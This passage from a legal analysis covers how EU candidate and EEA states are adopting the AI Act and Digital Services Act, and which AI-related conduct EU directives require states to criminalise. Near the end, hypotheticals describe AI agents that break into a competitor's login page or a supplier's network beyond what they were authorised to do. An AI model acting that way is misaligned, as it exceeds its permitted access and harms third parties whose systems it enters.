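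Moldova's main planning document is a national AI programme for 2026–2030, which is meant to set out how the country will write the AI Act into its own law. The government was still working on the programme's concept in 2026, the first year it covers, but wants to complete most of the legal and institutional work between 2025 and 2027. Moldova's commitment on platforms is more specific, because its accession programme requires a law based on the Digital Services Act by the end of 2026.

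Ciobanu writes that Moldova's timetable for AI rules is closely linked to the accession talks. Like Ukraine, Moldova has also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI. A future Moldovan AI law could therefore draw on both the convention and the EU's AI Act, although the convention is much more general and does not prescribe the Act's risk categories or fines.

### Albania and Montenegro

Albania has a complete bill based on the Digital Services Act. Reçi (2026) explains in *DSA-Aligned Platform Regulation in Albania* that the country's infrastructure and energy ministry proposed the bill to help meet the benchmarks of Chapter 10. The public consultation closed on 10 September 2026, but as of November parliament had not scheduled a debate.

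The ministry calls Albania's bill a partial transposition because it leaves out provisions that cannot apply to a country outside the EU. The rules for web hosts and ordinary platforms would take effect six months after publication, and those for very large platforms and search engines after twelve months. The rules for very large platforms and search engines would lapse when Albania's accession treaty enters into force, since the Commission would then take over most of the supervision of these services.

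Krivokapić and Muftić recommend instead that a country close to accession prepare its regulators and not take on the Commission's tasks. Albania would take on the hardest of those tasks for a short time. If parliament passed the bill in early 2027, the rules for the largest services would apply from early 2028. Albania could join the EU as early as 2029 if it keeps to its timetable, so a new regulator would have perhaps a year or two to make companies such as Meta and Google take it seriously.

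The expiry clause also looks too narrow, because on accession parliament will have to repeal Albania's copy of the rules for smaller platforms too.

Albania has been less systematic on AI. Its best-known step came in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI assistant called Diella as the "minister" responsible for public procurement. The announcement created no rules for companies that develop or use AI. Earlier that year, the government had ordered a one-year block on TikTok after a schoolboy was stabbed to death in a fight that followed an online quarrel. The Digital Services Act did not require the block, and the EU would normally allow one only as a last resort.

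The EU has put little pressure on candidate countries to pass AI laws, even on Montenegro, the candidate closest to joining. It provisionally closed Chapter 10 with Montenegro in December 2024, four months after the AI Act entered into force, although Montenegro had no AI law. Montenegro must still be ready to apply the act when it joins.

European Western Balkans' *Montenegro and Albania make strong progress, while others stagnate* (2026) reports that, in the Commission's latest assessment, both countries improved their preparation in most chapters, while the rest of the region stagnated.

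### The rest of the Western Balkans

Serbia was the first country in the region to take AI policy seriously. It adopted a national strategy in December 2019, more than a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. It issued ethical guidelines for AI in 2023, set up a working group to draft an AI law in 2024, and adopted a second strategy, for 2025–2030, in January 2025. Serbia's accession talks made little progress for most of this time, but the government wanted to build a technology industry and could pursue that aim whether or not the talks advanced.

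Officials in North Macedonia were still preparing a national AI strategy in 2025. Western Balkans Info Hub's *Aligning North Macedonia's AI Policy with the EU* summarises an analysis warning that failure to align with the AI Act could delay accession. That risk seems unlikely to matter soon, because the country's accession talks are stuck over constitutional amendments and an AI law would not change that.

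In 2025, Bosnia and Herzegovina had no countrywide AI law or strategy. Its constitution divides powers between the state and two largely autonomous entities, so even deciding which parliament should pass such a law could take years. However, the country adopted a data protection law modelled on the GDPR in January 2025, which suggests that it can pass EU digital legislation when the EU makes doing so a clear priority.

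Kosovo had no AI law in 2025 either. Its parties failed to form a new government between the February election and the end of the year. Kosovo's data protection law, which draws on the GDPR, dates from 2019, when parliament was working more normally.

### Türkiye

Türkiye has the oldest association agreement of any candidate and some of the toughest platform rules. Amendments made in 2020 to its 2007 internet law require social networks with more than a million daily users in Türkiye to appoint a local representative and answer individual complaints within 48 hours. If a network refuses to appoint a representative, the authorities can ban advertising on it and eventually have its bandwidth cut by up to 90%. Parliament tightened the rules again in 2022. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires foreign platforms to appoint a representative, but it does not provide for cutting their bandwidth.

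Turkey's government adopted a national AI strategy in 2021. In June 2024, an opposition member of parliament introduced an AI bill with fines of up to 35 million lira or 7% of annual turnover for prohibited uses. The figures match the AI Act's €35 million or 7%, but 35 million lira was then worth only about €1 million. The bill was only a few articles long and did not reproduce the act's detailed requirements.

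Unlike the other candidates, Türkiye has a customs union with the EU, which gives it an added reason to copy EU product legislation. A 1995 decision of the Association Council requires Türkiye to adopt the EU's technical rules for the goods in the customs union, and in return the EU can recognise Turkish testing bodies. The AI Act's rules for AI in machinery or medical devices would fit this arrangement, but its rules on employers or the police would not, because the customs union is about goods.

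### Norway, Iceland and the EEA

The three EEA states outside the EU must adopt new single-market law, but only after the joint committee adds it to the EEA Agreement. This can happen quickly. The GDPR began to apply in the EU on 25 May 2018 and in the three states on 20 July. The Digital Services Act has taken much longer. The EU adopted it in October 2022, and in mid-2025 neither it nor the AI Act was part of the agreement.

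Both acts give the Commission sole responsibility for parts of their enforcement, but in the EEA states the EFTA Surveillance Authority usually performs the tasks that the Commission has in the EU. The parties therefore have to settle, for instance, who could fine a Norwegian developer of a general-purpose model. The committee also has to add the 2026 amendment to the AI Act to the EEA Agreement, because it is a separate act.

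In June 2025, before the committee had decided, Norway's government opened a consultation on a short bill that would make the AI Act itself part of Norwegian law, with the necessary EEA adaptations. The government proposed that Nkom, the communications authority, coordinate supervision, and it hoped the law would take effect in late summer 2026.

Norwegian companies have a practical interest in the AI Act being added to the EEA Agreement, because until then Norway has the same status under the act as any other non-EU country. If that were still the case in December 2027, a Norwegian company selling AI recruitment software in Sweden would need a representative in the EU.

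Iceland has had a national AI policy since 2021 and will adopt the AI Act through the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement. Its voters' rejection of new accession talks does not change this.

### The cases compared

| State | Instrument and status | EU act followed | Drafting method | Enforcing body | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | AI law, in drafting | AI Act | Ukraine's own law, "analogous" to the act | New regulator planned | Working group first met June 2026 |
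| Ukraine | Media law, enacted | Audiovisual Media Services Directive | National law based on the directive | National broadcasting council | In force since March 2023 |
| Moldova | AI programme for 2026–2030, in preparation | AI Act | Not settled | Authority to be chosen | Most legal work planned for 2025–2027 |
| Moldova | Digital services law, planned | Digital Services Act | National law based on the act | National regulator | Due by end of 2026 |
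| Albania | Digital services bill | Digital Services Act | Partial copy; some rules lapse on accession | National regulator; Commission for the largest services after accession | Consultation closed September 2026 |
| Montenegro | No AI law when Chapter 10 closed | None | None | None | December 2024 |
| Serbia | AI strategy, adopted; AI law, in drafting | AI Act, for the planned law | Not settled | Not settled | Strategy 2025; working group 2024 |
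| North Macedonia | AI strategy, in preparation | None yet | None yet | None yet | 2025 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | No countrywide AI law or strategy | None | None | None | 2025 |
| Kosovo | No AI law | None | None | None | 2025 |
| Türkiye | Internet law, enacted | None | Türkiye's own rules | Telecoms regulator | 2007; amended 2020 and 2022 |
| Türkiye | Opposition AI bill | AI Act, mainly its fines | Selective copying | Not settled | June 2024 |
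| Norway | Draft AI law | AI Act | The act itself, with EEA adaptations | Nkom as coordinator | Consultation June 2025 |
| Iceland | AI policy, adopted; AI Act to follow through the EEA | AI Act | The act itself, with EEA adaptations | Not settled | Policy 2021 |

### Agreements, accession prospects and domestic politics

The type of agreement a candidate has with the EU does not reliably predict whether it is copying EU digital law. Albania and Bosnia and Herzegovina both have Stabilisation and Association Agreements (SAAs), but Albania has a full platform bill and Bosnia and Herzegovina has very little comparable legislation. Ukraine's agreement is stricter than Albania's, yet Ukraine is not clearly further along in adopting these rules. The agreement type is more useful for predicting how a country will draft its law. Norway can make the AI Act itself part of its law because the EEA Agreement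 is designed to incorporate EU acts, whereas Albania has to remove or rewrite the parts that depend on EU membership.

The pattern of adoption fits better with how close each state is to accession. *EU says Ukraine must speed up rule of law reforms* (Powers, 2026) reports that the Commission singled out Ukraine, Moldova, Montenegro and Albania as frontrunners in November 2026. Three of the four have planned or drafted laws based on a specific EU act, and their own documents link those laws to the accession talks. Serbia is the only other Western Balkan state that had started on an AI law by 2025.

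Montenegro doesn't fit, unless the incentive to copy EU rules weakens when accession is close. A government that expects to join in ten years has little reason to hurry, and one that expects to join in two can wait for the regulation itself to apply. The incentive may be greatest for countries in between, such as Ukraine, Moldova and Albania. However, this is a guess from four countries, which have more in common than their prospects of joining. The Commission has given all four one-year roadmaps, The Brussels Times reports, and Ukraine has had EU-funded help with this law. Prospects, pressure and assistance tend to come together, so these cases cannot show which matters most.

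Domestic politics best explains the measures that do not come from EU law, such as Albania's TikTok block, Ukraine's Telegram bill and Türkiye's bandwidth cuts. It also explains some of the gaps. Kosovo, for example, could pass little legislation in 2025. Krivokapić and Muftić suggest that some gaps also exist because governments benefit politically from them. A government that relies on friendly websites and anonymous accounts, for instance, may not want an independent platform regulator.

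### Access to the EU market as a rival explanation

Some of these states might have adopted AI rules just to sell to the EU. Ukraine's ministry has cited market access as a reason for such rules from the start, and in 2026 it predicted that the planned law would help developers "confidently enter international markets". Yukhymenko also warns that ignoring European standards would shut Ukraine out of one of the world's largest technology markets.

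The argument is much stronger for companies than for parliaments, because exporters have to meet the EU's requirements whether or not Ukraine has an AI law. The ministry's sandbox and training therefore serve exporters' needs more directly than a statute would. A national law might still help indirectly, by creating a pool of experienced lawyers and testers or by reassuring foreign customers.

Unlike the candidate states, Switzerland is not trying to join the EU, though it depends heavily on the EU market. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and change Swiss law where necessary, rather than adopt an equivalent of the AI Act. It wanted to keep Swiss products' access to the EU market through agreements on recognising product tests. Türkiye had not adopted the AI Act's product rules by 2025 either, although its customs union with the EU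 offers a clearer reward for doing so.

Of the candidates, Serbia is the most likely to have legislated anyway, because it began so early. Ukraine would probably have passed some kind of AI law too, since even Fedorov thought companies needed a legal framework, but it might have been lighter and come closer to 2030. In September 2026, when the working group was already working on the bill, Euronews' *Kyiv's digital minister* (2026) reported that Fedorov's successor wanted Europe to use Ukraine as an "AI sandbox". A government that hopes to attract companies this way has a commercial reason to keep its rules flexible rather than copy the AI Act in full.

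## What EU law requires states to criminalise when AI is involved

The third premise, that EU law requires member states to make certain AI-related conduct a crime, is correct. The duty comes from four directives rather than the AI Act. They deal with violence against women, child sexual abuse, attacks on computer systems and payment fraud. The EU adopted three of them before AI image generators reached the public, so whether those three cover a new kind of abuse often depends on wording that predates it.

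### The ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems, including nudification apps, that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

The text that the European Union adopted in July sets different conditions for sellers and users. A company may not market a system whose purpose is to generate such images. It also may not market an ordinary image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them, unless the generator has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A business that merely uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the prohibited material, so an advertising agency whose image tool produces a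 nude by accident does not break it.

The ban covers audio as well as pictures. "Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, not the scene, so the ban would cover a believable nude of a real politician standing on the moon but not a cartoon. The person depicted must explicitly consent to the generation itself. Brightening an existing intimate photograph or changing its background does not break the ban, but making it more revealing does.

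A company that breaks the ban risks an administrative fine at the AI Act's highest rate, but the act creates no crime or prison sentence. A member state that makes its own penalties criminal has to respect the rule against trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence. The European Union states in the preamble that the ban does not prevent prosecution under other laws, and it cites the directives on child sexual abuse and violence against women.

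Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supported the ban because existing rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly address how sexual deepfakes spread on platforms. The ban goes further by covering how companies make them and supply the tools. It does not cover private individuals who make deepfakes at home, and only criminal law can reach those people.

### The EU's power over criminal law

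Article 83 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU allows the European Parliament and the Council to set minimum rules on criminal offences and penalties, but only by directive. The AI Act is a regulation, and the EU based the 2026 amendment on Article 114, which concerns the single market.

The power covers particularly serious cross-border crime in the areas listed in the treaty: terrorism, trafficking in human beings and sexual exploitation of women and children, drug trafficking, arms trafficking, money laundering, corruption, counterfeiting of means of payment, computer crime and organised crime. AI is not on the list, so a new AI offence has to fit under one of these headings unless the Council adds another by unanimous vote with the Parliament's consent. The Council added breaches of EU sanctions this way in 2022.

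The list of crimes in Article 83 has had odd effects. *Directive (EU) 2024/1385* joins two of the list's entries in a chapter headed "Offences concerning sexual exploitation of women and children and computer crime". The Commission also proposed a common definition of rape, but several governments argued that Article 83 did not cover it, and the final directive leaves it out. EU law therefore requires states to punish people who publish certain sexual deepfakes, but has no common definition of the rape of an adult.

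Under Article 83(2), the EU can also require criminal penalties where they are essential for enforcing rules it has already harmonised. It used this power for market abuse in 2014 and for environmental crime in 2024. The AI Act harmonises national rules, so the EU could in principle require states to criminalise breaches of the Act's bans, but it has not done so.

Directives of this kind usually set a minimum level for the maximum sentence in national law. If a directive requires a maximum of at least one year in prison, the penal code must allow a sentence of a year or more for the worst cases, but a court can still impose a fine for a mild one. States may also criminalise conduct the directive does not cover and set harsher penalties than it requires.

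Denmark is an EU member state but has an opt-out from this part of EU law, and none of the four directives binds it. If Albania or Moldova joined, it would have to accept these rules unless it negotiated a similar exemption.

### Sexual images of adults

Directive 2024/1385 deals with violence against women and domestic violence, though its protection extends to all victims of the offences it defines. The text of the Council of the EU (2024) lists seven, from female genital mutilation to cyber flashing, which means sending someone unwanted sexual images. Article 5 is the one most relevant to AI. It requires states to punish anyone who intentionally does any of the following:

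- makes intimate or sexually explicit images of a person accessible to the public online without that person's consent;
- produces or alters images so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then makes them accessible to the public online without consent;
- threatens to do either of these things in order to coerce someone.

The requirement covers publication only if it is likely to cause the person serious harm, but the prosecution does not have to show that the harm occurred. The national maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison, and states have until 14 June 2027 to pass the necessary laws. The directive lists no exceptions, but states must respect freedom of expression and of the arts and sciences, which could protect some satire or reporting.

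The preamble gives AI as one way to manipulate an image and states that the offence includes deepfakes, but the article itself does not mention AI. Someone who made the same image with ordinary editing software would commit the same offence.

The directive's wording leaves a gap for the most typical product of a nudification app, a picture that shows a clothed woman as if she were standing naked. The clause on genuine images covers pictures of a person's "intimate parts", but the clause on manipulated images mentions only "sexually explicit activities", which may not include standing naked. A prosecutor could try the clause on genuine images, but the body in the picture is not the woman's own. The AI Act's ban avoids this problem by naming intimate parts. A company could therefore be fined millions for selling an app, while a member state need not make it a crime to post the pictures that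 the app usually makes. Many states will probably close the gap in their own laws, since the directive lets them go further.

### Child sexual abuse material

Directive 2011/93 is broader, because it covers making and possessing images as well as sharing them. It uses the older term "child pornography", which it defines to include depictions of real children, depictions of people who appear to be children, and "realistic images" of a child engaged in sexually explicit conduct or of a child's sexual organs, for primarily sexual purposes. The preamble to the 2026 AI Act amendment confirms that child sexual abuse material includes wholly synthetic material.

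The conduct must be intentional and "without right". This phrase allows for police investigations and some medical or scientific work, and the preamble to the AI Act amendment also mentions testing an AI system for compliance with the ban. States had to comply by 18 December 2013. The maximum prison sentence in national law must be at least one year for possession or knowing access, two for distribution and three for production.

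States may exempt people who produce and possess realistic images solely for their own use, if they made them without pornographic material showing real children or people who appear to be children, and there is no risk that the images will spread. States may exempt images of an adult who looked like a child. They also have discretion over material that young people above the age of consent make and keep with each other's agreement.

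### The planned replacement

The EU has nearly finished replacing this directive. The European Commission issued its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* in February 2024. According to the European Parliament's *Fight against child sexual abuse*, members approved their negotiating position in June 2025 by 599 votes to 2, with 62 abstentions. Agence Europe's *Reform of CSAM directive takes shape at end of third interinstitutional negotiations* reports that Parliament and the Council agreed in principle on the scope and some of the main definitions in March 2026. They reached a provisional deal on the whole text on 22 June.

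A Parliament committee approved the deal on 4 November, according to BILL's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*, a page that tracks EU legislation. The Parliament and the Council still have to adopt it formally. The 2011 rules remain in force until they do and states have changed their laws.

The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines* reports that the deal would make it a crime to build an AI system for making child sexual abuse material, to modify one for that purpose or to pass one on. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that acquiring or possessing such a system would also be a crime, and gives the penalty as up to two years in prison. If the provision follows the EU's usual formula, states would have to set a maximum sentence of at least two years.

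Beyond AI, the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) describes new offences for producing, possessing or spreading instruction manuals for abuse, higher maximum penalties for several crimes, and more time for victims to report them. States would have three years to write the directive into national law, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse* (2026). If the directive is formally adopted in early 2027, some countries may not have the new AI offence until 2030.

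The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, welcomed the deal for closing gaps that offenders have exploited, including differences between national laws (IWF, 2026). Those differences matter because if one member state punishes people who supply a tool and its neighbour does not, suppliers can operate from there.

### Hacking and payment fraud

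Directive 2013/40 requires states to criminalise entering a computer system intentionally and without right by breaking through a security measure. They must also criminalise disrupting systems, damaging data and intercepting private transmissions. States may exempt minor cases. The maximum prison sentence in national law must be at least two years, or at least five for serious damage, attacks on critical infrastructure or attacks by a criminal organisation.

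An attacker who tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's network commits the same offence as one who types the commands, because the directive defines the offence by its result and the attacker's state of mind, whatever the technique. It therefore did not need updating when AI became good at hacking. The Council of Europe's older convention on cybercrime contains similar offences.

Directive 2019/713 on payment fraud works in a similar way, but some of the best-known AI frauds may fall outside it. Article 6 covers causing an unlawful transfer by entering or altering computer data without right. This includes using an AI-generated face to pass a bank's identity check and then emptying a customer's account. If a criminal instead clones a chief executive's voice and persuades an accountant to make the transfer, it is hard to say that anyone interfered with the data, because the accountant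 was authorised to use the system and entered the payment personally. The caller has still committed fraud under national law, but the directive probably does not require states to criminalise it.

The table sets out the main elements of the four directives.

| Directive | Conduct most relevant to AI | Mental element | Main limits | Lowest permitted maximum sentence | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
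| 2024/1385, violence against women | Publishing genuine or manipulated sexual images without consent, or threatening to | Intent | Publication must be likely to cause serious harm; freedom of expression, arts and sciences | 1 year | 14 June 2027 |
| 2011/93, child sexual abuse | Producing, distributing, possessing or accessing abuse material, including realistic images | Intent; for access, also knowledge | Conduct must be "without right"; optional exemption for some private images | 1 year for possession or access; 2 for distribution; 3 for production | 18 December 2013 |
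| 2013/40, attacks on information systems | Illegal access, interference and interception; supplying hacking tools | Intent; for tools, also intent that someone use them for a crime | Authorised access; minor cases; for access, a broken security measure | 2 years; 3 or 5 in aggravated cases | 4 September 2015 |
| 2019/713, payment fraud | Causing unlawful transfers through systems or data; supplying tools for fraud | Intent; for transfers, also the aim of unlawful gain | Conduct must be "without right" | 3 years for such transfers; 2 for tools | 31 May 2021 |

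### Offences that name AI and offences that merely cover it

None of the four directives names AI in the definition of a crime. Directive 2024/1385 comes closest because it covers manipulated material, which according to its preamble includes AI-made deepfakes. Directive 2011/93 covers "realistic images", which AI can now produce in large numbers. The planned child abuse directive would go further by making certain dealings with AI systems offences in themselves.

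The directives on hacking and payment fraud are general laws that cover AI use without mentioning it. The same applies to other offences in Directive 2024/1385, such as cyber stalking. A man who uses an AI agent to track his former partner's movements can commit this offence if the surveillance is repeated or continuous and likely to cause her serious harm.

The third premise is therefore true under either of two meanings of "AI-related". If the term covers every crime that someone could commit with AI, EU law has required such offences for over a decade, and a country that copied Directive 2013/40 in 2016 already has one. If it covers only offences written with AI or manipulated material in mind, the requirement is recent and almost entirely about sexual images. Under this narrower meaning, a new hacking law in a candidate country would be little evidence that the EU is spreading AI-specific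 criminal law.

### Testing the definitions on hard cases

In the table below, "requires" means that a directive obliges states to punish the conduct as a crime, "permits" means that a directive expressly leaves the choice to states, and "silent" means that no directive deals with the point. Where EU law is silent, states can still create their own offence, within the limits of fundamental rights.

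| Case | Position under EU criminal law |
|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake of an adult, made but never shared | Silent; requires a crime if the maker threatens to publish it in order to coerce someone |
| Fully synthetic child | Requires a crime if the image is realistic; permits states to punish or exempt some purely private use |
| Maker of a tool that others use for crime | Requires a crime for tools made for hacking or payment fraud; for sexual images, only if the maker intentionally helps an offender |
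| Election deepfake | Silent, unless the content is criminal for another reason |
| Agent that intrudes into a computer system | Requires a crime if a person intended the intrusion; silent if nobody did |

### A deepfake made but never shared

Directive 2024/1385 requires states to criminalise producing a manipulated image only if the same person then makes it accessible to the public. EU law therefore does not require states to criminalise the conduct of a man who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop. Some summaries leave this unclear. Azevedo, in *The Criminalization of Non-consensual Sexual Deepfakes*, writes that states must criminalise the creation and dissemination of such images, and Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world* refers to their production and dissemination. Both descriptions are accurate only if they mean that one person does both.

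Sending the image to others is harder to classify. Under the preamble, material is accessible to the public if it could reach a number of persons. Posting to a group chat with two hundred members probably meets this test. A message to one friend probably does not, even though the colleague may find it just as humiliating.

The argument for punishing creation is that the image violates the victim's dignity from the start and that the victim cannot control whether it leaks. The argument against is that police would have to search people's devices for pictures nobody else has seen, and that the offence might cover teenagers whom most people would not want to prosecute. The EU chose to require punishment only after publication, but member states can punish creation too.

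Making a sexual image of someone under 18 may be a crime under Directive 2011/93, the child abuse directive, even if the maker never shares it. *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* (Rigotti, Pasvanti Gkioka and colleagues, 2025) examines how this directive overlaps with Directive 2024/1385 where sexual imagery shows minors. For adults, the offence under Directive 2024/1385 depends on consent and likely harm, while under the child abuse directive the child's agreement generally does not matter.

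The optional exemption for private images may contain a loophole. It applies if the maker used no pornographic material to produce the images, and an ordinary school photograph is not pornographic. A state that adopted the exemption could therefore protect someone who turns a classmate's photograph into a realistic sexual image and keeps it. Another possible reading is that a manipulated photograph of a real child is a depiction of that child, which the exemption does not cover, and not merely a "realistic image". This is the better reading given the directive's purpose, but the text does not settle it.

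### A child who does not exist

An EU directive requires states to treat an AI-generated picture of a child who has never existed as child sexual abuse material if the picture is realistic and primarily sexual in purpose. Cartoons would usually fall outside this definition because they are not realistic, and so would written stories because the directive covers only visual depictions.

One justification appears in a draft recital of the new directive, which Loiseau proposed to amend in *62 Amendments of Nathalie LOISEAU related to 2024/0035(COD)*. According to the recital, viewing such material is often the first step towards abusing a child in person, whether the images are real or merely realistic. This claim about offenders' behaviour could prove weaker for synthetic images than for real ones. A more practical reason is that if synthetic images were legal, defendants could claim that real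 ones were synthetic, and the prosecution would have to prove otherwise for each image.

The exemption for private use is difficult to apply to AI. It does not cover images produced using certain real material, and some models were trained on collections of internet pictures that included photographs of real abuse. If training data count as material used to produce an image, users of those models cannot rely on the exemption, yet they cannot easily find out what the training data contained. An online generator may also store the image on a company's servers, which makes it difficult to argue that there is no risk of it spreading.

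Jeroen Lenaers, who led the Parliament's work on the new directive, said after the June 2025 vote that "lifelike AI material will be treated the same as real material". Treating them the same would rule out this exemption.

### A tool-maker whose users commit the offence

Directive 2013/40 already requires states to criminalise supplying computer programs designed or adapted primarily for hacking, if the supplier intends that someone use them for that purpose. Under the preamble, this should be direct intent, so that companies can sell tools for testing security. The offence would therefore cover a developer who trains a model to break into banks and sells it to criminals, but not a company that sells a general coding assistant, even if the company knows that a few customers will misuse it. Directive 2019/713 contains a similar offence for payment fraud tools.

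Neither directive on sexual images has an equivalent. States must punish people who aid and abet the offences, which could include the operator of a website that knowingly helps users create abuse material. But a prosecutor has to connect the operator to an offence by a user. This is often impossible with a nudification app for pictures of adults, because a user who never publishes the result has not committed the offence in Directive 2024/1385. Under the AI Act's ban, by contrast, an authority can fine the company for the app itself, without finding a user who posted a picture.

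The planned child abuse directive would create a separate offence for AI tools. *Ending child sexual abuse* (Gavrilova Nikolaeva, 2026), a statement by the liberal group in the Parliament, describes the offence as covering the development of AI tools specifically to generate child sexual abuse material. On that description, someone who retrains an open image model on abuse pictures would commit the offence before anyone used the new model. The company that released the original model would not, though it might break the AI Act's ban if its safeguards were inadequate. It is sensible to deal with poor safeguards under the AI Act and reserve the criminal offence for deliberate design, because it is hard to prove what a large company intended.

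### An election deepfake

EU law does not require states to criminalise making or posting a deepfake in which a candidate appears to admit taking bribes, even if it is released two days before a vote. Article 83 lists neither elections nor disinformation.

Other EU rules do apply. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to create a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, with lighter duties for satire and art. A campaign agency that ignored this duty could face an administrative fine. The duty would not cover an anonymous supporter who made the video at home. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections.

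Member states can criminalise more than EU law requires. In 2025, Italy created an offence of spreading AI-falsified images, videos or voices of a person without their consent, punishable by one to five years in prison. The material must be capable of deceiving people and must cause the person unjust harm. The offence applies beyond elections, but someone standing for election could rely on it. A candidate country that copied the provision would be following Italian law rather than meeting an EU requirement.

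Directive 2024/1385 requires member states to criminalise publishing a fake video that shows a candidate engaged in sexually explicit activities, if the candidate did not consent and the video is likely to cause them serious harm. Targeting someone because they are a public representative is an aggravating circumstance under the directive.

The EU would probably struggle to create a crime of election manipulation by AI. The Commission asked in 2021 to add hate speech and hate crime to the Article 83 list, but by 2025 governments had still not agreed unanimously, as the change requires. They would be no more likely to agree on the limits of political speech.

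### An agent that intrudes on its own

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to collect price data from its competitors' public websites. The agent reaches a login page, finds a weakness in it and takes the data behind the page. A competitor has lost control of confidential information and a security measure has failed, but no person decided to break in.

Directive 2013/40 requires intent, and an AI agent cannot be a defendant. According to the preamble, the directive does not impose criminal liability where people lack criminal intent, for example because they did not know that access was unauthorised. EU law therefore does not require states to criminalise an intrusion by a company's AI agent if the company's staff neither wanted nor expected it.

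The case is harder if the agent has intruded into systems before. In many European legal systems, people act intentionally if they foresee that something may happen and accept it. The directive does not define intent, so a manager who knows about earlier intrusions and keeps running the agent could be guilty in one member state and not in another. Prosecutors would need evidence of what the manager knew, which the agent's logs might provide.

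If a bank hires a firm to test its security by attacking its systems with an AI agent, the firm's access to those systems is lawful. If the agent also enters the network of the bank's software supplier, the bank's permission does not cover that access, because the bank cannot consent on the supplier's behalf. However, the testers would normally not have intended to enter that network.

Companies can also be liable under the directive, but only if someone in a leading position commits the offence for the company's benefit, or if poor supervision by such a person allows someone under the company's authority to commit it. An AI agent does not count as a person under the company's authority, so the clause on poor supervision does not apply unless a human commits the offence. A state that wants to punish companies for badly controlled agents would have to create its own offence, perhaps based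 on negligence.

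## How EU criminal law reaches states outside the Union

The four directives bind only EU member states. A candidate or associated country has no duty to create the same offences unless one arises from its association agreement, its accession talks or a Council of Europe convention. The Council of Europe is a 46-member human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the EU. The three sources of obligation overlap a good deal, so it is easy to credit the wrong one when a country changes its penal code.

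### The justice titles of the association agreements

The opening article of the EU–Ukraine agreement treats economic law and criminal law differently. It puts "the progressive approximation" of Ukraine's legislation under the aim on trade and the internal market, while the aim on justice, freedom and security is only to "enhance cooperation". Article 1 of the EU–Moldova agreement makes the same distinction. Albania's agreement, in the World Trade Institute's copy, links approximation to economic and international cooperation.

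Article 22 of Ukraine's association agreement provides that the parties "shall cooperate" against crime, including cybercrime, and Article 16 of Moldova's is similar. Police forces can meet this duty by exchanging information or training together. Neither article specifies what the penal code must punish or how severely. Ukraine would probably breach Article 22 by refusing all cooperation on hacking, but not by failing to copy the EU's directive on the subject.

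When the negotiators wanted a change in criminal law, they tended to name an international treaty instead of an EU act. Article 8 of the EU-Ukraine Association Agreement commits the parties to promote international justice by "ratifying and implementing" the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Ukraine signed the agreement in 2014 but did not ratify the statute until August 2024, despite this express commitment.

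The justice titles also lack the long lists of EU acts that make the economic parts of these agreements strict. dcfta.md's *Content of RM-EU Association Agreement* shows only one annex under Moldova's justice title, on personal data. None of the four directives appears to be in the other annexes either. Two of them did not exist in 2014, but the negotiators also left out the common offences that the EU had already adopted on child sexual abuse in 2003 and on hacking in 2005.

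The one real exception is in financial cooperation, where Ukraine and Moldova agreed to approximate their laws to the EU's 1995 convention on fraud against its budget, which requires criminal penalties. The 2022 association agenda for Moldova, reproduced by Lexaris, calls for anti-fraud legislation "as envisaged in the relevant Annexes". An association agreement can therefore extend EU criminal law to a non-member state, and these two do so where the EU's own money is at risk. A contractor who forged invoices for an EU-funded road would commit fraud under these rules whether or not they used AI.

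An association agenda sets out joint priorities and has less legal force than an association agreement. On violence against women and child sexual abuse, Moldova's agenda refers to Council of Europe conventions, not EU directives.

Albania's agreement is less clear. Article 70 might in time cover the whole acquis, including criminal law. But it refers to the law of the "Community", and when Albania signed in 2006, the EU still made nearly all its criminal law outside the European Community, under a separate part of the treaties. On a strict reading, the clause therefore excludes criminal law. The EU has since replaced the Community and absorbed its powers, so the clause arguably now covers everything the EU does. Even then, Albania would only have to try to align its laws. Ministers could not easily make this duty firmer, because Article 118 allows them to take binding decisions only in cases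 the agreement provides for.

### The June 2026 positions on Ukraine and Moldova

Accession is a much stronger route. The EU opened the fundamentals cluster with Ukraine and Moldova in mid-June 2026, according to EU4Moldova's *EU opens first accession negotiation cluster with Ukraine and Moldova* (2026). The cluster includes Chapter 23, on the judiciary and fundamental rights, and Chapter 24, on justice, freedom and security, which contain most of the EU's criminal law.

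The Council of the EU set out what it expects of Ukraine in a common position dated 12 June. Its position on Moldova, dated the same day, uses much of the same wording on crime.

| Subject | Ukraine | Moldova |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime law | Invited to "fully align" and to join the Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention | The same |
| Cybercrime in practice | More staff for the national cybersecurity system | Better forensic tools; formal cooperation between the cybersecurity agency and the cybercrime centre |
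| Child sexual abuse, including online | EU notes a plan to align fully | EU notes a plan to align fully and to improve investigation and prosecution |
| Violence against women | EU notes plans for full alignment | EU "stresses the importance" of full alignment |
| Results (interim benchmark) | "Tangible progress" towards a solid record of investigations, prosecutions and final convictions | The same |

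The differences are small. The wording on violence against women may be firmer only because Ukraine had promised full alignment in its negotiating position and Moldova had been vaguer.

None of these passages mentions AI. The AI-related offences are in the directives that "the EU acquis" covers in each field. Full alignment on cybercrime requires the hacking offences in Directive 2013/40, which apply whether or not the intruder uses an AI agent. Full alignment on child sexual abuse and violence against women requires criminalising realistic synthetic images of child abuse and the publication of sexual deepfakes. Ukraine has agreed to all of this, although the common position does not spell it out.

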